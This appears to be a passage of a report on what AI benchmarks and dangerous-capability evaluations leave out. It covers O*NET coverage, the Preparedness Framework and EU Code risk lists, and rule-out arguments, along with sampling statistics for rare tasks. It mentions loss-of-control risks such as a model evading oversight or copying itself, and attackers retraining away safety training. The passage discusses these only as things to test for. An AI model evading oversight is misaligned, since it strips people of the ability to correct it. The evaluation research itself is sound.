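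A different mapping can give a very different result. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, compared 452 public benchmarks with the same 41 activities and found that they covered only 24. The other 17 were physical and managerial activities, such as operating vehicles, coaching and negotiating. Hudson had ten times as many benchmarks as Wang and colleagues but found 11 fewer activities. This is probably partly because the agent benchmarks include robot tasks and simulated social encounters. The methods also contributed, since Hudson assigned whole benchmarks by the main type of mental work they require, whereas GPT-5 matched each task to every activity that might apply.

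A test can also cover all of a short list with relatively few tasks. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) describes one that uses 263 tasks to cover all 35 of the broad abilities that O\*NET calls skills, such as reading comprehension and negotiation. Coverage within a single occupation can be much lower. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) presents a benchmark based on business cases and reports how many of each occupation's mid-level activities it includes. The 117 items matched to procurement clerks involve only one of their 10 activities. Models scored 0.93 on the items for survey researchers, but there were only 13 of these, and they involve one of the occupation's 11 activities.

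| Tests examined | List used for comparison | Entries covered |
|---|---|---|
| 43 agent benchmarks | 23 job families | 13 (57%) |
| 43 agent benchmarks | 41 work activities | 35 (85%) |
| 452 public benchmarks | 41 work activities | 24 (59%) |
| 263 purpose-written tasks | 35 skills | 35 (100%) |
| 117 business-case items | 10 activities of procurement clerks | 1 (10%) |
| 13 business-case items | 11 activities of survey researchers | 1 (9%) |

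Specialised tests that do exist can still have little influence on a model's overall rating. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, combined the 452 benchmarks into ratings for different areas of banking. The weight of each benchmark is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how well it separates the best models, what share of recent models have a score on it, and how recent those models are. A test that separates models very well (0.9) but that few developers run (0.2), and mostly on older models (0.3), gets a weight of

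0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054.

This weighting is sensible for ranking models, because a score that few models have is a poor basis for comparison. But it tends to discount niche tests, and Hudson acknowledges that a compliance test highly relevant to a bank could lose most of its weight. Hudson also found few widely used benchmarks for compliance reasoning, financial-crime investigation or Australian regulation, and recommends that banks test models on their own tasks in those areas.

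### Work that O\*NET misses

All these percentages depend on O\*NET. Wang and colleagues chose it partly because it describes human jobs without regard to what AI developers are working on. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) notes that researchers widely regard it as the best source of neutral, comprehensive information on the US labour market. O\*NET's weaknesses mostly concern small, new or secret occupations.

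Many of the 93 O\*NET titles without detailed data are "All Other" categories, such as those for engineers, managers and mathematical scientists. An engineering specialism too new or too small for its own title falls into one of these categories and has no task statements in O\*NET, so test-makers cannot sample its tasks and an audit cannot count them as missing.

Even when a small occupation has its own O\*NET entry, there is often no reliable figure for weighting it by employment or wages. O\*NET divides some jobs more finely than the Bureau of Labor Statistics does in its employment and wage statistics. The Bureau has published a way of matching the two systems, but the only headcount available for a narrow specialism may be the total for a broader group. The Bureau's wage survey also leaves out the self-employed and the armed forces. The official classification puts some foreign counterintelligence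 officers in a leftover category for military officers, so they have neither a wage figure nor a task list. Public descriptions of intelligence jobs can cover secret work only in general terms.

O\*NET's surveys also concentrate on typical workplaces. To find enough people in a rare occupation, O\*NET looks in the industries and firm sizes where that occupation is most common. This saves a lot of effort, but O\*NET acknowledges that it can bias the results if people elsewhere would answer differently. A chemist who tests paintings for forgery at an auction house would probably never receive a questionnaire, because most chemists work in other industries.

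New kinds of work enter O\*NET slowly and gradually. The government revised its occupational classification in 2018, and O\*NET adopted the revision with release 25.1 in late 2020. Between surveys, O\*NET uses job advertisements to update the technologies linked to each occupation, and it has used ChatGPT to help identify tasks involving drones. Job advertisements are quicker than surveys, but they omit work that employers don't advertise, such as a new method of fraud and much of what a small research team invents.

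Researchers must also decide which O\*NET tasks an AI system could plausibly do, and their answers vary widely. Wang and colleagues counted 5,806 computer-based tasks in 743 occupations. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), by several of the same researchers, used a different filter and kept 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. The same benchmark could therefore cover almost three times as large a share of the second list as of the first.

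A single task statement can also describe very different work. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) points out that a task that sounds suitable for AI may in practice depend on physical access or real-time interaction. Hua and colleagues add that the statements are abstract, while the work varies between institutions and changes over time. "Prepare adjusting journal entries" could refer to the accounts of a corner shop or of an insurer operating in 30 countries, and a test that includes the shop's accounts would count as covering the insurer's.

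### Tasks that the tests only partly check

Even a task that appears in a benchmark may yield little evidence about the work it represents. In October 2026, Hua and colleagues examined all 25 public "Integration" tasks in APEX-SWE, in which a model must connect business and cloud software. Each task requires some output that should be drawn from a given source, such as a file of customer records. Hua and colleagues read the test code to see how much of that output's content the tests compare with the source.

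The tests checked all of it in 12 tasks, part of it in 10 and none of it in three. So in 13 of the 25 tasks, a model could alter data and still pass. Hua and colleagues confirmed this for two tasks by running deliberately faulty scripts. One of these tasks asks the model to archive tickets from a customer-support system. The faulty script passed all 14 tests without ever contacting the system. It uploaded a file containing only column headings and reported that it had archived zero tickets. For the other 11 tasks, the researchers relied on reading the code. Two of them, working separately, agreed on 21 of the 25 tasks. After the team had clarified its definitions, a third matched the final classification on all 25.

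The result means that coverage figures can overstate the evidence. Hua and colleagues classify the file-upload task in APEX-SWE as both carrying out a procedure and keeping records, so an audit of coverage would credit the benchmark with both activities, even though the tests check only the procedure. The result does not mean that models cheated, or that their scores would fall by half under better tests, because a model that does the job properly passes either way.

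Of the 13 incompletely checked tasks, 11 produce a collection of records, whereas 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks produce a single record or value. In a collection, an unusual case that calls for expert judgement may be one row among thousands, and a test that checks only the file's format would miss an error in that row. Such a test can be simple to fix when a correct source is available. For the file-upload task, Hua and colleagues added one comparison between the uploaded rows and the original file, and all three of their faulty scripts then failed.

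## What do tests for dangerous capabilities leave out?

Dangerous-capability evaluations start from a harm that the developer wants to prevent, whereas benchmarks of economic work are meant to resemble a sample of what people do. The developer chooses a few areas of risk and describes how someone could cause severe harm in each (a threat model). It then picks the steps where an attacker would most need help and tests the model on tasks that stand in for them. Choosing tasks deliberately makes sense because they are so rare in ordinary work, but each stage can still leave out specialised abilities.

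OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards before release, or even during development. It is a useful case because the company explains many of its choices.

### Which risks a developer tracks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI tests every major new model for these. A risk must meet five conditions to join the list, and each condition excludes some risks.

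| Condition | What it requires | Example of what it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a path from the AI capability to severe harm | Harms that nobody has thought of |
| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm | Skills that very few people are able or allowed to test |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An attack that kills 200 people |
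| Net new | The same people could not do it at the same scale and cost with older tools, such as those of 2021 | Harms that attackers could already cause just as easily |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it | Slow damage that people could still repair |

Measurability is the hardest condition for risks from specialised abilities to meet. In the same revision, OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risks on a separate research list. It explained that some basic information about nuclear weapons is public, but the expertise needed to make a working one is extensive and classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Risks on the research list get further study and periodic reviews, but they have no capability threshold and are not routinely measured at each release. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse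 dangerous questions about weapons and checks that they do, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer.

The condition is reasonable because a threshold that nobody can measure cannot trigger a safeguard, and a poor test might give false reassurance. OpenAI also points to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which limit what an attacker could do with knowledge alone. But a skill that fewer people can test is less likely to appear in the regular tests. If a release report has no nuclear result, that is therefore no evidence that the model lacks nuclear expertise.

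The revision also removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns this risk to the company's rules on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risk did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm.

How severe a harm must be to count is a choice. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would count under this framework but not under the older one.

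Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its main safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds. The plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cover monitoring, alignment and containment, and do not mention any new risk areas. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company was still using the existing thresholds to classify its newest model in September 2026.

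Other developers also work from fixed lists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks mostly cover familiar categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and do not describe a process for detecting new threats. But the scores reflect written commitments, so a company may search more widely than it has promised to.

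### The EU's four risks

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce "systemic" risks. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain, a voluntary code of practice gives detailed guidance on how to comply. Developers who sign the Code must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents;
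- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The Code therefore restores two subjects that OpenAI had taken off its tracked list, nuclear risk and manipulation. The table compares the three documents.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | EU Code |
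|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Defined tiers of capability | Listed |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research list | Research continues, no tiers | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Defined tiers | Listed |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Exploratory, mainly monitoring after release | Listed |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked, related abilities on the research list | Defined tiers, mostly exploratory | Listed |

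*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Code's list of relevant capabilities is explicitly non-exhaustive, and that developers must also look proactively for potential harms before and during development. This addresses the weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in most company frameworks.

However, a developer can address every risk on the EU's list and still have no test result for some of the specialised skills involved. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) that the Act does not specify which technical evaluations count as meaningful evidence. OpenAI's newer framework covers all four risks, but OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better response to many forms of manipulation than testing beforehand. OpenAI also repeats that nobody can fully study the nuclear weapons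 risk without access to classified information.

### From a risk to a test task

After choosing a risk, the developer decides which users it is worried about. OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices (people with basic technical training) enough help to create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human intervention, given the right equipment. A model that greatly helped a trained specialist with a known threat would apparently meet neither description. The newer framework puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in its lowest tier.

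A focus on novices is reasonable because they far outnumber experts, so a model that makes them dangerous adds many potential attackers. But this focus draws attention away from help that only a specialist could use. By contrast, one of the two biological scenarios in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is about highly skilled people with high-impact weapons.

Developers can also use tests in one subject as a proxy for another. OpenAI prioritises biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. The two fields may share much of the necessary skill, such as planning experiments and finding out why they failed. But biological tests cannot detect knowledge that is needed for chemistry and not for biology.

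Developers then decide which steps to test. OpenAI's biological evaluations cover five stages, from the first idea to release, and include questions about laboratory problems. Test-makers often concentrate on bottlenecks, the steps at which most attackers would fail. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a project has five steps, and a person without AI succeeds at them with probabilities of 90%, 90%, 10%, 50% and 90%. The chance of completing all five is

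0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6%. A model that raises the third step from 10% to 50% multiplies this chance by five, to about 18%. One that raises the fourth step from 50% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.8, to about 6.6%. If evaluators can afford to test only one step, they should test the third.

This reasoning depends on experts having identified the right bottleneck. If they have confused the third step with the fourth, they will test the less important one and may miss the fivefold increase. An attacker who is a chemist would also get stuck at a different point from one who is a programmer. Once models can help with the third step, the fourth becomes the main obstacle, so a test that suited last year's models may measure the wrong skill this year.

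Evaluators cannot ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they use proxy tasks that are easier or safer than the task that matters, such as a multiple-choice exam in place of laboratory work or a hacking puzzle in place of a company's network. OpenAI runs automated tests like these on every model that its framework covers and sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. If a model stays below that score, an internal safety group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can also order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or probing by experts. But if the automated tests miss a specialised ability, the experts who would have recognised it may never examine the model.

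### Weapons and hacking in popular benchmarks

General benchmarks do little to fill these gaps. Prandi and colleagues examined 194,955 questions from six of them to see how well they match the EU's Code. Most came from MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ, a test of social bias. The others tested reasoning, common sense, truthfulness and, in Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with any of the Code's 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies it tested, then decided which of these contribute to each of the four risks.

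| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN knowledge and reasoning |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, 11 on self-reasoning |

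No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Even the small percentages in the table overstate how much the questions reveal about dangerous abilities. Of the 1,595 questions counted under cyber offence, 1,353 concern whether a model tends to suggest or assist illegal activity. Most questions counted under loss of control come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. The 88.2% for manipulation comes mainly from ordinary factual questions, which the audit counted because it treated a wrong answer as a sign that the model invents information.

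The counts for rare subjects are uncertain. The researchers checked the labels against human judgements on 597 questions and found substantial agreement. But if the labels are roughly right, a sample that small probably included no questions about CBRN weapons or offensive hacking. The percentages also depend on how the researchers assembled the collection. MMLU contributes 115,700 questions, mostly training material supplied with the exam, while developers report scores on a test set of only about 14,000.

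A more important limitation is that all six benchmarks are general. The audit included no specialist security tests, although its survey of developers' reports found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It also left out coding benchmarks because they seemed to have little direct bearing on safety. The result therefore shows that scores on these general benchmarks provide almost no direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, not that those capabilities go untested. This makes developers' specialist tests all the more important.

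Public tests on the EU's risks do exist. Emmerson and colleagues selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and grouped them under the four risks, though they acknowledge that coverage is uneven and that some harms may be missing. Their website gives each model a safety score for each risk. The score mainly reflects how the model behaves when it receives a harmful request. To take ability into account, users can combine the safety score *s* with the model's score *c* on a general intelligence index:

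*s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*,

where *w* is the weight the user gives to ability. A model with a safety score of 80 and an intelligence score of 60 gets √(80 × 40) ≈ 57 if *w* is one half. The formula uses the same intelligence score for weapons, hacking and manipulation. A model with mediocre general ability but unusual skill in one dangerous speciality would therefore look safer than it is.

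### What Meta left untested

In May 2026 Meta published its safety assessment of Code World Model, a fairly small model for writing and reasoning about programs. Meta was unusually open about what the tests omitted. It tested cybersecurity skills with a multiple-choice exam and 62 practical challenges, and said these underrepresented long attack campaigns, cloud systems and situations involving deception. The model had only two basic tools and 15 minutes for each attempt, though Meta had found that longer attempts barely improved the results.

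The first cyber scenario in Meta's threat model is an automated end-to-end attack on a well-protected corporate network, but its evaluation did not include a realistic corporate network, with identity systems, monitoring software and defenders who respond. Meta tested skills that such an attack would require, such as finding weak services and writing code to exploit them, and based its conclusion on those tests.

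The biological tests were also incomplete. They covered knowledge and experimental design, which Meta acknowledged are not the only abilities that could help someone cause harm. Meta also excluded tasks that involve images or very long documents, so the tests did not measure, for example, whether a model could spot a mistake in a photograph of an experiment.

Meta did not retrain the model to remove its safety training or strengthen its harmful abilities. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But Meta released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain it. OpenAI's framework gives retraining as an example of what evaluators should do if they plan to release a model's weights. Meta says it wants to try retraining in future assessments.

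Meta judged that releasing Code World Model would add little risk because it generally performed about as well as three existing open models or worse. This is a sensible way to estimate what one release adds, and the small model was unlikely to be exceptionally dangerous. But the comparison covers only the skills that Meta tested. The results would have been the same if the model had been much better than the others at something else. Stelling and colleagues have a broader concern that standards could weaken across the whole industry when developers measure risk against their competitors.

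### Ruling out a danger with an easier task

Developers can defend incomplete tests with a "rule-out" argument. If a model fails at an easier version of a dangerous task, it presumably cannot do the real thing, so there is no need to test every detail. The argument has four premises:

1. An attacker could not cause the harm without a particular ability.
2. Any model that has this ability would also succeed at the proxy task.
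3. The evaluators brought out the model's abilities at least as well as an attacker could.
4. The model failed at the proxy task, consistently enough to exclude bad luck.

If all four are true, the model cannot give an attacker the missing ability. The argument is attractive for rare, specialised tasks because evaluators don't need to simulate a whole attack if the model cannot do a simplified part of it.

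Meta's test on practice machines from Hack The Box, a training website for hackers, comes close to the ideal case. Testers told each model what kinds of weakness the machine had. When the model failed at an intermediate step, they gave it the answer and let it continue. Even so, none of the four models took control of any of the ten machines in ten attempts each. Someone attacking a well-defended company would get no such help. The results were therefore good evidence that the models, as tested, could not carry out such an attack alone, but much weaker evidence that they could not help a skilled person. On average, the models completed between 41% and 54% of the intermediate steps, and a human attacker might need help with only one.

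The first premise fails if there is another route to the same harm. Experts list the steps they know, but a model might skip one of them, or an attacker might hire someone to do it. The premise is most likely to hold when every known route requires the same ability and the attacker has no other way to get it.

The second premise fails when a task that people find easier is harder for a model. Meta also ran its four models on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges graded by how quickly people solved them in competitions. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the comparison models, solved none of the 18 medium challenges but one of the eight hard ones. It would have been wrong to conclude from its failure on the medium challenges that it could not solve any hard ones. The single success could be luck, or a published solution might have been in the model's training data. Still, the example shows that ranking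 tasks by how hard people find them does not guarantee the second premise. The premise is more likely to hold when the proxy is part of the real task.

The third premise depends on elicitation. Some models in Meta's tests described in general terms how to solve a challenge but didn't try to solve it, which Meta thought might be due to their safety training. An evaluator who recorded this as inability would underestimate the models, because an attacker might get around the training. OpenAI therefore tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, at their most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats each result as a lower bound, because later tools may bring out more capability. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability can therefore become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act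 for tacitly assuming that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which they consider a poor fit for agents that act and adapt on their own.

An invented example shows how much the evidence depends on these premises. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. With a good proxy and good elicitation, a model with the ability fails the test 5% of the time and a model without it fails 90% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to

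(0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. Now suppose elicitation is poor, so that models with the ability fail half the time and models without it fail 95% of the time. A failure then lowers the chance only to about 5.5%, which may be too high when the possible harm is thousands of deaths.

The fourth premise no longer holds when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Suppose that models in the example now pass the proxy 98% of the time whether or not they have the dangerous ability. A pass then leaves the chance that a model has the ability at 10%, where it started. In its newer framework, OpenAI accepts that some evaluations can help rule out a new level of danger, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it. Saturation therefore means that the test can no longer show that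 a model is safe, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous.

This happened with OpenAI's Astra model in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that, given Astra's preliminary results, it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen relevant material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. OpenAI reports that Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and that it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

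OpenAI also had experts lead tests against a browser and an operating system with strong defences. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September the company concluded that the model had reached the Critical level, which requires such abilities "in many hardened real-world critical systems". Once the easier benchmark was saturated, evaluators demonstrated a model's abilities directly instead of inferring its limits.

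Demonstrations of this kind are strong evidence, but each one covers a particular target. OpenAI's published examples involve browser software and an operating system, and do not directly test whether Astra could attack other targets, such as the control system of a chemical plant. To test a less common target, evaluators would need a realistic copy of the system and people who understand it, and both may be scarce. The loss of easy proxies is therefore likely to increase demand for the specialised tests that are hardest to build.

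When evaluators can neither demonstrate nor rule out a dangerous capability, OpenAI has sometimes treated the model as having crossed the threshold for it. This lowers the risk of missing a dangerous ability but can restrict a model that lacks it. The precaution requires a threshold, and OpenAI's 2025 framework has none for nuclear expertise, so doubt about a model's nuclear abilities would not automatically trigger it.

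## How likely is a test set to miss a rare task?

Experts who choose tasks for a dangerous-capability evaluation can miss an ability that none of them thought of. Random sampling can include tasks that nobody thought of, but it can still miss a rare task by chance. The probability of missing it is easy to calculate.

Suppose one kind of task makes up a share *p* of the target distribution. A task drawn at random belongs to some other kind with probability 1 − *p*. If evaluators draw *n* tasks independently, the probability that they get none of the rare kind is therefore

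(1 − *p*)^*n*.

GDPval's public set has 220 tasks. A random sample of that size would have about an 80% chance (0.999^220) of missing a type of task that makes up 0.1% of all work. With the full benchmark's 1,320 tasks, the chance falls to 27%. Evaluators would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one of that type (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05).

| Share of all work | Chance that 220 tasks miss it | Chance that 1,320 tasks miss it | Tasks needed for a 95% chance of including it |
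|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | Under 0.001% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 27% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 88% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99% | 300,000 |

The last column is roughly 3 ÷ *p*, so a kind of task that is ten times rarer needs a sample ten times larger. A single task gives evaluators only one success or failure to go on. They would have to draw three million tasks to expect 30 of a kind with a 0.001% share.

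These figures apply to one specific kind of task. A sample of 220 tasks will probably include some rare ones. In the invented economy described earlier, about 22 of the 220 would come from the long tail, but the sample would miss about 928 of the tail's 950 kinds of task.

### Why real benchmarks do worse

The formula assumes that evaluators can draw from the whole target distribution. In practice, *p* is the task's share of the sampling frame, which may be zero. GDPval's selection rules left out penetration testers, so the probability of missing their tasks is 1, however many tasks are drawn from the 44 occupations it covers.

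Filters can have a similar effect without removing a kind of work completely. Suppose a rare kind of task makes up 0.1% of the drafts, and reviewers reject nine out of ten tasks of that kind because they cannot find a second expert to check the answer. If they keep everything else, the share falls to about 0.01%. The chance that a test of 1,320 tasks includes at least one then drops from 73% to 12%.

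The draws may also not be independent. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) gives the example of a butterfly collector, who tends to find members of one species together, so it is more realistic to treat each day's catch as an independent draw than each butterfly. Benchmarks have similar clusters. The original APEX-Agents had 480 tasks but only 33 simulated projects. If one project in 100 involves a bankrupt client, the chance of missing this situation is less than 1% with 480 independent draws, but 72% with 33 independent projects.

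Deliberate selection can also favour rare tasks. About two of the 65 tasks in JobBench's main set are for petroleum engineers, a far larger share than their share of US jobs. A random sample of 65 pieces of work would almost never include any of their work. The formula therefore applies only to random sampling, and a test-maker's choices can make a rare task much more or much less likely to be included.

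### When a model fails every attempt

Even if a test includes the right task, the model may need many attempts to succeed. The same formula applies, with *p* now standing for the model's success rate. A model that succeeds at rate *p* fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures at the usual 95% level. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to

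3 ÷ *n*.

This is the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to doctors reading reports of operations without a single complication. The approximation works well for about 30 or more cases. If a model fails 30 times out of 30, its true success rate could still be near 10%, and someone who tried 20 times at that rate would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Likewise, a model that passes 30 times out of 30 could still have a failure rate near 10%.

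With fewer attempts, evaluators should use the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). JobBench could provide only two attempts for many occupations, and a model that fails both could still have a success rate of up to 78%. In Meta's test on ten practice machines, each model made ten attempts per machine and never took control. Ten failures on one machine are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% on that machine. Pooling a model's 100 attempts lowers the limit to 3%, but this applies only to the average across the machines. A model that could take control of one machine 20% of the time, and never of the others, would average 2%, which is below that limit.

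*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of cases, so a thousand failures with a poor prompt put a tight upper limit on the success rate with that prompt only.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

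A random sample also gives some evidence about the kinds of task it missed. The next task drawn is more likely to be of a new kind when many tasks in the sample are the only ones of their kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War.

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain the problem with an urn of coloured balls. After drawing some balls and putting each one back, what is the probability that the next has a colour that has not yet appeared? This probability is the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds of thing that a sample has not yet shown. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

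*f₁* ÷ *n*,

where *f₁* is the number of kinds that appear exactly once and *n* is the size of the sample.

Suppose an accounting firm draws 200 jobs at random from its records. Four common kinds appear 71, 45, 30 and 14 times. Another eight kinds appear twice each, and 24 appear once. The estimated missing mass is 24 ÷ 200, or 12%, so about one in eight future jobs should be of a kind not in the sample.

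This works because any of the 200 jobs could equally have been the last one drawn. If drawn last, 24 of them would have been unlike any of the other 199. The method assumes that the next job has about the same chance of being new. According to Lee and Böhme, the estimate's average bias is at most 2 ÷ (*n* + 1) for a sample of *n* jobs, or about one percentage point here, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of *n*.

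The 12% figure doesn't show how many kinds are missing. There could be 12 kinds with a share of 1% each or 1,200 with a share of 0.01% each. Eriksson distinguishes the missing mass from the number of new kinds a further sample would contain and from the total number that exist. The 12% figure also doesn't show whether a model can do any of the missing work. If a model succeeds at 90% of the jobs of familiar kinds, those jobs contribute 0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 79 percentage points to its overall success rate. The unseen 12% could add 0 to 12 points, so the overall rate lies between 79% and 91%.

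This calculation is a simple case of one that Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) use in *Blind-Spot Mass* to apply Good–Turing reasoning to machine learning. They extend the idea from unseen kinds to those with too few examples, and show how much the result depends on how kinds are defined. In recordings from wearable motion sensors, they started with 14 activities, such as walking, then divided them by sensor tilt and movement intensity to get 78 kinds. Much more of the same data then fell into kinds with few examples.

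About 95% of another set of recordings, divided still more finely, was in kinds with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues got the same figure from 275 hospital admissions sorted by detailed diagnosis. They interpret the match as a sign of a general problem, but they chose how finely to divide the data, and 275 admissions are too few to include five examples of very many diagnoses. The accounting firm could likewise merge its 24 single jobs into six broader kinds with four examples each, and its estimate would fall from 12% to zero without any change in the work.

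### How many theorems does a model know?

In June 2025, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied this kind of estimate to language models. A model asked to name some theorems will usually mention Pythagoras's and other famous ones, and may not name a rare theorem that it knows even after hundreds of requests. Their method, KnowSum, estimates how many more items would appear if researchers kept asking. It has five steps:

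1. Ask the model the same question many times. For theorems, the researchers made 30,000 requests for 20 names each; for diseases, 3,000 requests for 50 names each.
2. Discard invented answers by checking the names against reference works, such as Wikipedia and a standard catalogue of human diseases.
3. Merge different names for the same thing.
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
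5. Use these counts to predict how many new items would appear in 100 times as many further answers.

The fifth step extends Good–Turing from the next draw to a long series of draws. If researchers take *t* times as many further draws as they already have, the basic prediction for the number of new kinds is

*t* × *f₁* − *t*² × *f₂* + *t*³ × *f₃* − …,

where *f₂* is the number of kinds that appeared twice, and so on. For another 200 jobs at the accounting firm, *t* is 1 and the prediction is 24 − 8 = 16 new kinds, because the terms for the four common kinds cancel out. For 100 times as many jobs, the formula breaks down. Its first two terms are 2,400 and −80,000, and the later ones are vastly larger. KnowSum therefore uses a smoothed version that shrinks the weights and ignores items that appeared often.

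The researchers tested nine models. The table shows seven of them, with answers counted as theorems only if their names included that word.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share named | Diseases named | Estimated total | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-V3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| LLaMA-V3-3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 1,374 | 3,002 | 46% |
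| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 213 | 686 | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

Models usually named only part of what they were estimated to know, with a median across all nine of 61% for theorems and 54% for diseases. Li, Xin and colleagues give a lower typical range of 20% to 50%, which also reflects their other experiments, on searching medical literature and on the variety of models' answers. The estimates also changed some rankings. For example, ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o had the higher estimated total because more of its answers were rare.

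The totals seem to be poor measures of knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost certainly knew more than 201 theorems and is unlikely to have known fewer than the smallest LLaMA model. The count probably depends heavily on how much a model varies its answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Clearer instructions, requests for longer lists and more random sampling all increased the totals. The researchers acknowledge that naming a theorem is different from understanding it.

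Extrapolating by a factor of 100 is another weakness. The KnowSum researchers checked their method by hiding part of the data and predicting what it contained. The predictions were accurate, but the checks only went up to three times the size of the visible sample. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) proves that reliable prediction is possible only up to a multiple proportional to the logarithm of the sample size. The KnowSum researchers asked for 600,000 theorem names, and the natural logarithm of 600,000 is about 13. The proof does not set an exact cut-off at 13, but 100 is far higher. A model also tends to avoid repeating itself within a list, so the names are not independent, and the effective sample size may be closer to 30,000, the number of lists.

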